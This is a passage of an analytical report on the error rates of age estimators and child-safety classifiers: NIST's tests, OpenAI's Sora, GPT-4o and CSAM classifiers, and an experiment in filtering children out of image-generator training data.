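Innovatrics's program had one of the lowest mean absolute errors for young adults in these portraits, at 2.3 years, but it still estimated that more than a fifth of West African girls were 25 or older. Dermalog's program had the opposite regional pattern among girls. No single correction would therefore work for every estimator, and a company would have to measure the errors of the one it uses.

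Developers can change these rates quickly. Neurotechnology's next program, from July 2024, missed 9% of West African girls and 10% of West African boys, down from 64% and 84%, but its rate for East Asian boys stayed at 37%. The MAE for people aged 18–24 fell only from 3.7 to 3.2 years, which barely reflects the large change for some groups.

A program can also overestimate the ages of a group's younger members and underestimate those of its older members. When overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative, Cognitec's program had a higher average error for West African girls and women than for any of the other eleven combinations of sex and region at every age from 14 to 21. From 40 to 45, its average error for them was the lowest. A pull towards common ages could produce this pattern if it were stronger for groups that are rare in the training photographs. A threshold of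 25 would then risk passing the group's teenagers as adults, while the underestimates would mostly affect women old enough to pass anyway.

Hanaoka and colleagues expect programs to do worse with groups that are scarce in their training data but cannot check this. They use country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and leave out countries with a long history of immigration from other continents, including the United States, Britain and France. The results therefore include no direct miss rate for groups such as Black girls born in the United States.

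Some groups are small. Among 17-year-olds, they range from 316 West African boys to 1,563 East Asian boys. NIST gives the 22% for Innovatrics an uncertainty of plus or minus 4 percentage points. Several entries for Eastern European boys are 0% with zero uncertainty, because NIST's method redraws samples from the people tested and cannot produce a miss if none occurred. With just over 300 people and no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 1%.

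Average errors have since become more even across groups. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a set of slides for an April 2025 conference, lists MAEs from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 for East African women, and errors were larger for women than for men. Biometric Update reports that ROC's February 2026 program reached 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 for West African men, the lowest of any program for both groups. The May update further improved accuracy for East African women. These figures are all MAEs, so they do not show whether the remaining errors overestimate teenagers' ages.

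### Picture quality and the individual face

Poor pictures often make teenagers seem older. NIST's webcam images from the border have only about 38 pixels between the eyes, and travellers often face slightly away from the camera. The next table compares miss rates for ages 14–17 at a threshold of 25.

| Developer | Girls, office portrait | Girls, border webcam | Boys, office portrait | Boys, border webcam |
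|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Idemia | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Regula | 1.2% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Yoti | 5.6% | 19.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Jumio | 8.8% | 42.9% | 2.1% | 22.9% |

In 2014, NIST saw signs that programs overestimated age in poor webcam images, and suggested that the mix of people in them might be the cause. The newer report avoids that problem by comparing two pictures of the same person, taken no more than two years apart. Most programs still did worse on the webcam image. For East African women, the median error of an early Dermalog program rose by 3.9 years. Unissey's program, however, generally had smaller errors on the webcam images.

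Some errors in age estimates recur across pictures of the same person. NIST bought 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000 in the same pose. The programs in the first report almost always overestimated his age, often by about five years, and the error persisted through most of the period. Estimates for consecutive photographs also differed by one to three years on average. Averaging the estimates from many pictures would reduce this daily variation but not the consistent overestimate. Likewise, averaging over the frames of a generated video would not correct an estimator that consistently misjudges the age of the person shown.

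### What carries over to generated people

The buffer arithmetic and the warning about MAE apply to any picture, but the error rates may not, because NIST compares each estimate with a date of birth. If a real 17-year-old looks 20 and the program outputs 20, NIST records an error of three years. A generated person who looks 20 has no other age, so the same estimate would be correct. In this respect, NIST's figures may overstate how often an estimator would misjudge a synthetic face.

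Other differences make estimation harder. The people in NIST's photographs mostly sat or stood facing a camera, alone, with nothing covering their faces. Generators also produce drawings, distant figures, bodies without a visible face, and skin smoother than any in the training photographs. The programs in NIST's test almost never rejected a picture, and Hanaoka and colleagues note that neural networks will process any array of pixels. An estimator may therefore assign a precise age to a cartoon character without any sign that the number is meaningless. If it finds no face, it can't estimate an age, and the company needs another way to judge the picture.

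Generated pictures of groups raise two further problems. The first is that the faces are small. If ten children stand side by side in a picture of a school play that is 1,024 pixels wide, each has about 100 pixels of width, and each child's eyes may be only 20 to 30 pixels apart, closer than in the border photographs. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST's results page now breaks down MAE by the distance between the eyes, which would help a company decide how small a face its filter can judge. The second problem is that false alarms become more likely as the number of people grows, since one flagged person is enough to block a picture. If a program flags 9% of 30-year-olds, as in the worked example, and its errors are independent, it would block 38% of pictures that show five of them.

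NIST also tests programs that receive an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age. A program can use this photograph to correct for a face that looks old or young for its years. Hanaoka showed that this reduced the MAE of one Idemia program from 3.0 to 2.0 years. The method can't work for a synthetic person, who has no earlier photograph with a true age. It could work for edits of real photographs, but only if the company had a dated picture of that person.

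The programs took between 0.03 and 1.2 seconds per picture on one processor core, and Regula's took 0.8. At that speed, Regula's program would take more than three minutes to check every frame of a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second. A company would need to use more processors or check only some of the frames.

There are fewer direct tests of age estimators on synthetic faces than on real ones. The study of 12,960 portrait prompts lacked the human ratings needed to distinguish the estimators' errors from the generators'. Wei and colleagues checked FairFace on both generated and real faces before using it in their audit. In the collections of real photographs that include minors, it was most accurate with children. That is some reassurance for using it to audit broad age groups, but FairFace cannot distinguish 17 from 18 because it puts both ages in the same band.

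Researchers, including Kolli and colleagues and Bouchaud, have also begun to use general models that can read images to estimate age from faces. NIST's results do not cover such models, because its participants submit specialised programs, none larger than about 4 gigabytes. A fair comparison would run both kinds on the same generated faces, with enough human ratings to establish each face's apparent age. Measuring a miss rate of about 2% to within 1 percentage point would require roughly 750 faces that look 17, and as many again for each group reported separately.

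## OpenAI's classifiers for depicted minors, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has published some error rates for the checks it built for its own generators, which NIST's tests do not cover. In a test, the classifier it made for Sora in 2024 identified about 98% of realistic children. Its successor for GPT-4o in 2025 identified 97%, but seems to have misclassified about a fifth of adults as children. The system cards for later generators give no such figures. A classifier for CSAM, released in November 2026, detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black and at least 84.5% in every other racial group reported. The Sora and GPT-4o classifiers examine what users upload, so their results do not measure how well OpenAI judges the age of people its own models generate.

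### The test of Sora's under-18 classifier

OpenAI wanted Sora's classifier to flag only realistic depictions of children. It was supposed to ignore cartoon and sketched children, because the company allowed them in non-sexual videos. OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images.

| Who the image shows | Images | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.9% |
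| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 97.4% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 958 | 99.3% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.2% |

The last column follows from the counts. The system card has the two adult accuracies the other way round, with 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones. This looks like a mistake, since the counts for realistic adults, 1,334 out of 1,370, give 97.37%. The false alarm rate for realistic adults is 2.6% by the counts but only 0.7% by the printed accuracy.

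OpenAI reports a precision of 81% for the classifier. Of the 366 images it wrongly flagged, 323 were drawings of fictitious children. Of the 1,591 realistic images it flagged, it was right about 1,555, or 98%. The classifier mistook drawn children for realistic ones much more often than it mistook adults for children.

OpenAI does not break the results down by age, which would make them more informative. Older teenagers probably account for many of the 34 misses. If a tenth of the children in the test were 17 and all the misses were among them, the miss rate at that age would be 21%, compared with 2% overall. OpenAI also does not explain how it decided which images showed children. If people labelled the images by eye and left out the doubtful ones, the test was easier than real use.

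OpenAI acknowledges that age-prediction models can be racially biased, for example by underestimating the ages of people from certain racial groups. In Sora, this bias would stop more adults in those groups from animating photographs of themselves. The Sora results are not broken down by race, and the test may have been too small for a useful breakdown. At a 2% miss rate, the classifier would miss about four children in a group of 200, which is too few to reveal anything but a large difference between racial groups.

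### Precision when few images show minors

Realistic children made up 32% of the test images. Sora's users presumably uploaded a much smaller share, and precision falls as minors become rarer. For uploads that show realistic people,

precision = *m* × *d* / (*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

Here *m* is the share of uploads that show minors, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate for adults. The next table applies Sora's rates (*d* = 97.9%, *f* = 2.6%) to 100,000 uploads.

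| Share showing minors | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9,786 | 2,365 | 81% |
| 1% | 979 | 2,602 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 2,625 | 4% |

If 1% of the uploads show minors, about 27% of the flags are correct. This estimate is based on only 36 false alarms in the test, and allowing for sampling error in that count, precision could be anywhere from 21% to 34%. If another 1% of uploads showed cartoon children, and the classifier flagged them as often as it did in the test, precision would fall to about 25%.

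A classifier with 27% precision can still protect children well. In the same example, it misses 21 minors among the roughly 96,400 uploads it accepts, so minors appear in about one in 4,500 accepted pictures, compared with one in 100 of all uploads. It also prevents about 2,600 adults from animating their photographs. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Refusing to animate a picture inconveniences its owner, but reporting the owner to the authorities on the same evidence would be indefensible.

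A second classifier that examines only the flagged pictures can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, precision at 1% minors would rise from 27% to 93%, and the two together would still detect 96% of the minors. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both classifiers will often mistake the same young-looking adults for minors.

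Even a small error rate also produces many mistakes on a large service. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that people were creating 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If half of these showed adults and a filter had Sora's false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag more than 50 million of them every week. At a rate of 0.1%, it would still flag 2 million. A company at this scale can't have people review every flag, so it needs either a very low false alarm rate or an automatic response that does little harm when the flag is wrong.

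### Labelling borderline cases as children

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o that could also transform uploaded pictures. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit photorealistic pictures of children. To enforce this rule, the company adapted Sora's under-18 classifier to give each uploaded image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. The correct label for an image showing both an adult and a child is "photorealistic child".

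OpenAI tested this classifier on close to 4,000 images, about half of which showed photorealistic people.

| Group | Images | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 97% | 80% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 77.6% | 80% |
| Either | 2,033 | 99% | 90.5% |

The number of adults the classifier mislabeled as children has to be estimated, because the table does not report it directly. The classifier failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. It missed only about 1% of all photorealistic people, or roughly 20, so it must have labeled nearly all of those 206 adults "child". That puts the false alarm rate for adults at 19–22%, compared with 2.6% in the Sora test. If 1% of the people in uploads were minors, only about one flag in 20 would be correct.

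OpenAI chose this deliberately. It tuned the classifier to label borderline or ambiguous cases as "child", and warned that younger-looking adults could be misclassified. The reasoning behind such a choice can be put as a rule. If missing a child is *k* times as harmful as wrongly flagging an adult, a company minimises the expected harm by labelling a person as a child whenever

probability of being a child > 1 / (1 + *k*)

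The threshold for answering "child" is 50% if mistaking a minor for an adult is as bad as the reverse, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. With a 10% threshold, a classifier should answer "child" for someone with a 20% chance of being a minor, although that answer will be wrong for four out of five such people. OpenAI has not published its threshold or how it weighs the two mistakes.

GPT-4o's more cautious classifier did not detect a higher share of children than Sora's. It caught 97%, compared with 97.9% for Sora's, a difference small enough to be chance. The later test may have been harder, with more teenagers and more adults who look young, which would make both of GPT-4o's error rates look worse than Sora's. To show whether the extra false alarms improved detection, OpenAI would need to run both classifiers on the same images or report one classifier's results at several thresholds.

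Tests of GPT-4o's whole safety system also show that added caution blocks more acceptable requests with some kinds of prompts than with others. The tests covered all kinds of violations, not only child safety. On prompts based on outside testers' attempts to get past the safeguards, letting the chat model refuse requests raised the share of cases without a violating image from 95.5% to 97.1%, but cut the share of acceptable requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the same refusals changed each share by only 0.3 percentage points. An under-18 classifier might likewise misclassify adults far less often in ordinary uploads than in a test full of difficult cases.

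### What each classifier checks

The published error rates for under-18 classifiers apply to the input side. The table shows the checks related to minors in four generations of OpenAI's products. "Known CSAM" means comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of previously identified abuse images. Thorn is a non-profit that makes child-protection software.

| Product | Prompts and uploads | Finished images or videos |
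|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Under-18 classifier, known CSAM, Thorn's CSAM classifier, classifier for sexual content involving minors | General moderation classifier, child-safety classifier from DALL·E, filter for minors |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Photorealistic-person classifier on uploads, known CSAM, Thorn's CSAM classifier | Thorn's CSAM classifier, classifier for sexual content involving minors, reasoning monitor |
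| Sora 2, September 2025 | Moderation classifiers, detection of possible minors in uploads | CSAM classifiers, reasoning monitor |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, 2026 | Checks on the request, reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |

OpenAI trained the reasoning monitor, a model that can read text and images, to apply the company's content policies. The monitor checks whether a picture breaks a rule, so it needs to assess age only if the rule depends on age. The Sora system card lists a filter for minors among the output classifiers but gives no test results for it.

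When a prompt doesn't specify age, such as a request to Sora for a video of a student, the under-18 classifier can check only the text. Any problem with the student's apparent age arises later, when the video is generated, so only an output filter can detect it.

### Scanning a video frame by frame

A video gives an output filter many chances to notice a violation and equally many chances to raise a false alarm. Sora's output classifiers scan two frames per second, and OpenAI blocks the whole video if they find it unsafe. The longest clips at launch lasted 20 seconds, which makes 40 frames. If one flagged frame is enough to block a clip, and each frame has the same independent probability *q* of a flag, then a clip with *n* scanned frames has the following probability of being blocked:

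1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A filter that detects only 10% of violating frames would catch 88% of violating 10-second clips and 99% of 20-second ones. But a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames would block 18% of harmless 10-second clips and 33% of 20-second ones.

However, frames are not independent, because two frames half a second apart usually show the same face in the same light. If the filter mistakes a woman of 22 for a 16-year-old in one frame, or a boy of 16 for an adult, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. Forty frames of one person therefore contain much less evidence than pictures of 40 different people.

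The effect depends on how much of the error persists from frame to frame. The next table compares three invented cases for a 20-second clip. In all three, the filter flags 90% of frames that contain a violation and 1% of frames that do not. In the middle row, half of the errors affect every frame of the clip and the other half occur at random.

| How errors behave | Violating clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
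|---|---:|---:|
| Independent in each frame | nearly 100% | 33% |
| Half persistent, half random | 95% | 19% |
| The same in every frame | 90% | 1% |

Real clips probably fall between the extremes, since NIST found both random and persistent errors in age estimates. Scanning more frames helps only with the random errors.

A company can reduce random false alarms by requiring more than one flagged frame before blocking a clip. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, requiring two flags out of 40 frames instead of one would cut the share of harmless clips blocked from 33% to 6%. The filter would also miss more real violations, and it would still block adults whom it consistently misjudges. OpenAI has not published how Sora combined the results from different frames, so nobody can calculate the error rate for whole clips from the rate per frame. Testing complete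 clips and counting each as one success or failure would measure the clip error rate directly.

### The system cards for later generators

The first Sora refused to animate uploads that seemed to show a minor. OpenAI relaxed this rule for Sora 2, saying it would instead apply tighter safety thresholds to anything generated from such uploads. This includes videos made with the cameo feature, which lets users insert their own likeness. At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads showing photorealistic people and blocked all video uploads.

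Under this policy, an adult whom the classifier mistakes for a minor can still make a harmless video, but a minor mistaken for an adult gets the looser thresholds, so more depends on the output filter. The Sora 2 card refers readers to the first Sora card for its protections against CSAM and reports no new test of an under-18 classifier. Its closest results are for sexual content involving adults, where the safety system blocked 96.0% of violating videos that did not use a real person's likeness and allowed 96.2% of acceptable ones.

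The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how well checks on prompts and images work together. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations of all kinds, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of those images each check would have stopped.

| Mode | Violating images | Caught by prompt check | Caught by image check | Caught by either | Missed by both |
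|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 685 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 27 |
| Thinking | 464 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 58 |

If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, they would together have missed about 20 images in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers are only slightly higher. A prompt and a finished picture evidently provide quite different evidence, unlike two neighbouring frames of a video. (Thinking mode missed a larger share, but it also drew violating images much less often, in 6.7% of attempts compared with 22%.)

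A check on the prompt can react to a stated age or to a word like "toddler", but an underspecified prompt contains no such cue, so detection depends almost entirely on the image check. In this test, the image check caught 87.3% of violations in standard mode, but its rate for pictures of apparent minors could be higher or lower.

OpenAI divided the results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 into nine policy areas, including sexual content, violence and self-harm, but did not report results for minors separately. The share of sexual-content prompts that led to an unblocked violating image fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with the larger Images 2.5 model. These percentages are consistent with a fall from four images to one in a set of 193 prompts, which could easily be chance.

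The cards for both versions mention several separate sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", so OpenAI has more data than it publishes here. If OpenAI is withholding the rest to avoid helping people get past the checks, it could still publish an overall detection rate and false alarm rate, as it did for Sora, because these would reveal little.

### The CSAM classifier of November 2026

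OpenAI published much more about a different tool, a classifier that other organisations can use to detect CSAM. It announced the classifier on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The accompanying model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers the training data, evaluations, performance by demographic group and known limitations.

Unlike an age estimator, the new classifier estimates whether an image is abuse material, without needing to work out an age. An ordinary picture of a child should therefore get a low score. The classifier also indicates whether the material may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes it as the first widely available classifier to do so.

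A company can also build a substitute by combining an age estimator with a nudity detector. This avoids training a model on abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most circumstances. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that classifiers trained on real abuse material recognise a broader range of signs, including in images where no face is visible. Training them requires access to confidential case data, which OpenAI obtained through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of CSAM.

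The classifier is meant for images that nobody has identified before. Fingerprint matching is enough for known images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes how the company already used both methods on uploads, with Thorn's classifier for new material.

In an evaluation on images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is consistent with finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags (1 / 0.52, or 1.9 times the precision). Reviewers would therefore have fewer images to check. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) rightly warns against reading the figure as an increase in detections, and notes that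 experts still have to assess the flagged images.

The numbers also imply that the old tool's precision was at most about 52%. If a share *p* of its flags were correct, the share for the new classifier is *p* / 0.52, which cannot exceed 100%. If the old tool's precision was 30%, for example, 700 of every 1,000 flags were false alarms, and the new classifier would produce 520 flags instead of 1,000, of which 220 would be false alarms.

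The two tools could detect equal numbers of abusive images and still both miss most of the abuse, because an image that both miss appears in neither count. Measuring the miss rate requires a collection in which the abusive images have already been identified, such as NCMEC's case data.

Newsroom America also reports results from three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. The video company invideo AI banned users in one in four flagged cases. SafetyKit, which provides content moderation, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children. These are different measures, since the first is precision at a strict threshold, the second depends partly on invideo AI's rules for bans, and the third is a detection rate for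 one kind of material.

A precision of 72% is impressive if abuse images are rare. If one upload in 10,000 is abusive and the classifier catches 85% of those, it can wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 30,000 to reach that precision. Sora's under-18 classifier wrongly flagged one realistic adult in 38, but its task was harder in one respect, because adults and teenagers can look very similar.

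Organisations must apply for access, which is free. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a group that makes open safety tools, explains that these organisations need a way for people to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Human review makes a false alarm less harmful to the person who uploaded the picture, but it does not help a child whose image the classifier never flags.

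### Whether misjudged age could explain the racial gap

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

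An overall figure could easily have hidden this gap. If 5% of the test images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87.5% of the rest, its total detection rate would be 86.2%, only slightly lower than without the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the breakdown. They expect other companies' classifiers to have similar problems, but nobody can check because those companies publish no model cards.

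They also describe the card's limitations section, which covers the lack of common standards in the field and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. OpenAI depends on collections that other organisations assembled, and results could differ with other training data. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories do not measure appearance. Two children with the same tag may have very different skin tones and features, and a developer can't tell from the tag alone which of these the classifier handles badly.

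Misjudged age is one possible cause. An image counts as CSAM only if it shows a child, so a classifier that takes a Black girl of 14 for a young adult may treat the picture as adult pornography. Adultification and the NIST results for girls born in West Africa both suggest this kind of error. The bias that OpenAI mentioned for Sora, in which software underestimates ages, would instead lead to more flags.

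However, the gap is large for an error of this kind. Suppose, as a simplification, that the classifier must recognise both a child and abuse, and that it recognises abuse 92% of the time in every group. To detect about 87% of images overall, it would have to recognise about 95% of the children. In images tagged as Black, it would be recognising only 67% of the children and mistaking the other third for adults.

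The next table gives the share of children whom an age estimator takes for adults, to show how far their apparent ages would have to shift. It reuses the earlier bell-curve example, in which the estimator has a mean absolute error of 3 years and a threshold of 18.

| Actual age | No shift | 2 years too old | 4 years too old |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| 14 | 14% | 30% | 50% |
| 17 | 40% | 60% | 79% |

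The gap between images tagged as Black and those in the other groups is 23 to 29 percentage points. In this example, a two-year shift adds only about 20 points for 17-year-olds and less for younger children. A four-year shift would add more than the full gap for teenagers but only 13 points for ten-year-olds. Age could therefore explain the whole gap only if the test images showed mostly teenagers or the errors were very large. It could more easily explain part of the gap.

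This calculation may understate the role of age, because the CSAM classifier does not apply an age limit of 18. If it flags an image only when it is confident that the person is a child, its effective age limit is lower, perhaps 15. Overestimating age even slightly could then cause it to miss children of 13 or 14. Requiring more confidence keeps false alarms low but makes these misses more likely.

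Other causes are at least as plausible. The training data may contain too few images of Black children. The images tagged as Black may more often be dark or blurred, or may show kinds of abuse that the classifier detects less well in every group. Chance could matter if the group is small. With 100 unrelated images, the sampling error on 61.3% would be about 10 points either way, too little to explain the gap. But many abuse images come in series that show the same child, and 100 images from five series would be much weaker evidence about children in general.

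A table of detection rates by race and age together would best distinguish these explanations. OpenAI reports results separately by estimated age, race and sex. The racial gap should be small for young children and widen towards 18 if misjudged age is the main cause, but it should appear at every age if the classifier is generally worse at interpreting images of Black people. Where investigators have identified the child, the table would need to use the age from case records, because an estimated age could contain the same bias as the classifier. For example, a Black 13-year-old whose age was estimated as 16 would be in the wrong row.

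False alarms on lawful pictures of adults would provide a second test. If the classifier overestimates Black people's ages, it should wrongly flag young Black adults less often than other young adults. There is no particular reason to expect that pattern if the cause is poor image quality or scarce training data.

Researchers without access to abuse material could also examine the age explanation. They could run ordinary photographs of children with known birth dates through an under-18 classifier like the one OpenAI built for Sora, then compare the miss rates by race and age. About 600 photographs per group would usually be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 5%. The result would not apply directly to the CSAM classifier, which was trained on different images, but it would show whether OpenAI's software for judging age has the same weakness.

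## An experiment in removing children from the training data

Child filtering takes place before a developer trains the generator, whereas NIST's and OpenAI's tests concern software that judges finished pictures. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training image models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data with most of the children removed. The filtered models drew recognisable children less often, and those children looked about seven years older, but a dozen attempts were usually enough to get one. The protection did not last in open-weight models.

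### The argument for child filtering

OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow safety recommendations from the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. One recommendation is to remove children from any training set that also contains adult sexual content. Removing only CSAM would not be enough, because image models can combine things that appear separately in their training data. For example, a model can draw an astronaut on a horse without being trained on any such picture. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than sexual content, and because removing all people would make a generator far less useful.

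The argument rests on three claims:

1. Software can find the children in a training set.
2. A model cannot draw what it has never seen.
3. A model that lacks an ability cannot easily gain it later.

Creţu, who works at the German research centre CISPA, says in a CISPA news article that there was little evidence before this experiment on whether the method worked (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

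### Can software find the children?

Pictures from the web are harder to check than the portraits in NIST's tests because many show children from behind, far away or in drawings. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, built a benchmark from such pictures. They took 10,000 images from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of captioned web images, keeping only those in which software had detected people. Two of the researchers then judged from apparent age whether each image was more likely than not to show someone under 18. Drawings, statues and partly visible bodies counted. They found a child in 1,675 images and no child in 8,262, and excluded the 63 they could not agree on.

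The two researchers disagreed little, given how much viewers' guesses about a single face vary. Most people in web pictures are probably well below or well above 18, and the researchers discussed the images they had labelled differently. Excluding the disputed images makes the benchmark slightly easier than real filtering, where a developer must keep or remove every picture.

Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that estimates age from faces, detected 64.1% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. It found no face in 15.5% of the images with children, so no age threshold could have raised its detection rate above 84.5%. Raising detection to 74.9% by changing the threshold would have increased the false alarm rate to about 28%. When Kireev and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3, a language model that read only the captions, detection rose to 75.3% with a false alarm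 rate of only 8.2%. But captions alone are a weak guide, because a caption about an actor at a film premiere may not mention the child standing next to him.

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on the same benchmark and on 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a larger collection of web pictures in which software had detected a face. Each entry in the table gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

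| Method | What it examines | Conceptual Captions | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The keyword "child" | Caption | 10.6% / 0.3% | 5.5% / 0.5% |
| Long keyword list | Caption | 57.0% / 24.7% | 37.6% / 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Caption | 58.8% / 5.9% | 67.5% / 7.0% |
| FairFace | Faces | 47.4% / 3.5% | 59.1% / 5.1% |
| MiVOLO | Faces and bodies | 46.9% / 1.6% | 59.1% / 1.3% |
| Amazon Rekognition | Faces | 64.1% / 5.1% | 86.1% / 7.1% |
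| LLaVA-7B | Whole image | 87.9% / 10.9% | 80.2% / 3.0% |
| LLaVA-7B and long keyword list | Image and caption | 93.9% / 35.0% | 87.3% / 18.1% |

LLaVA-7B is a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. The researchers asked it whether an image contained a child. On Conceptual Captions it did far better than any face-based program, presumably because it could use clues such as body size, clothing and surroundings. On LAION-Face, Amazon's service had a higher detection rate but more false alarms. Combining Amazon's service with DeepSeek gave the highest detection rate on that collection, 92.4%.

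FairFace and MiVOLO, which were both used in earlier audits of generated portraits, missed more than half of the images with children in Conceptual Captions. This suggests that neither program would be a good filter for pictures of all kinds, but it does not invalidate those audits, because a portrait nearly always shows a clear face. Letting MiVOLO examine bodies as well as faces raised its detection rate by less than one percentage point.

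LLaVA-7B detected 89.8% of the pictures with children when given both the image and its caption, with a false alarm rate of 13%. Adding a list of 556 terms raised detection to 93.9%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 22 points. The software looked for the terms anywhere in the caption, even inside longer words, so the term "brat" caused it to flag every caption containing "celebration". On the benchmark, adding the list removed about 26 pictures without a child for every additional picture with one.

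### The cost of filtering and the children left behind

The best method for Conceptual Captions took 0.17 seconds per image, and the best for LAION-Face took 7.5 seconds. Checking two billion images one after another would therefore take between 10 and 476 years, but a company would check many at once. Creţu and colleagues used the faster method to filter the 34 million images they had obtained from LAION-Face, which took eight processors nine days. The slower method would have cost an estimated $23,400 for the same images and taken about eight years without parallel processing. At the faster method's rate, two billion images would need about 4,200 processor-days, or just over four days on 1,000 processors. A large AI company could do this, but most university groups could not.

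The researchers used LLaVA-7B with the long keyword list on both collections. To estimate how many images with children this method missed, they multiplied the size of each collection by the share of images with children and by the miss rate. For Conceptual Captions, the share comes from two figures, because 41.9% of images contain people and 16.9% of those contain a child.

Conceptual Captions: 2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

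LAION-Face: 34,325,695 × 0.119 × 0.127 ≈ 519,000

The LAION-Face estimate is rough because its miss rate comes from only 237 images with children. Sampling error in that rate puts the range at about 350,000 to 690,000. The Conceptual Captions figure is a minimum because it leaves out any children in pictures where the first program detected no people.

Based on these numbers, filtering reduced the share of images with children from about 7% to 0.6% in Conceptual Captions and from 12% to 2% in LAION-Face. It also removed more than a quarter of each collection. In Conceptual Captions, about three quarters of the removed images did not contain a child.

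Software can therefore detect most images of children, but not all. Newer vision-language models would probably do better than LLaVA-7B, which is small and old by the standards of 2026, but commercial training sets are so large that even a better model would miss many images. If 7% of two billion images contain children, a filter that detects 93.9% of those images misses about 8.5 million, and one that detects 99.9% still misses 140,000.

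### Can a filtered model still draw a child?

For each collection, Creţu and colleagues trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered images. They used the 2022 design of Stable Diffusion 1 and kept the training method, the starting weights and the order of the data as similar as possible. Differences between the two models should therefore come mainly from the filtering.

Nobody can legally or ethically run this experiment with CSAM, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. This combines a child with something that changes the child's appearance, as does the content that filtering is meant to prevent. The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the results. Each person saw 12 images from one model, guessed the age of the youngest person in each, and rated how confident they were that the image showed a child wearing glasses, from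 −3 to 3. Each image received about five ratings.

Any rating of 1 or more counted as a success. The average share of successes, *r*, is the probability that one attempt works. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest number of attempts, *n*, that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If half of all attempts succeed, *n* is 5. This measure suits the problem better than the success rate alone because a generator takes only seconds per picture and the user can easily try again after a failure.

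The filtered model needed 12 attempts with Conceptual Captions and 9 with LAION-Face. By the formula, these counts imply success rates of about 23% and 30% per attempt. Koltermann reports that filtering added up to about ten attempts, so the unfiltered model must have needed only about two, which corresponds to a success rate of at least 78%. By that estimate, filtering blocked roughly 70% or more of the successes per attempt with Conceptual Captions, but it remains a small obstacle to anyone willing to try a dozen times.

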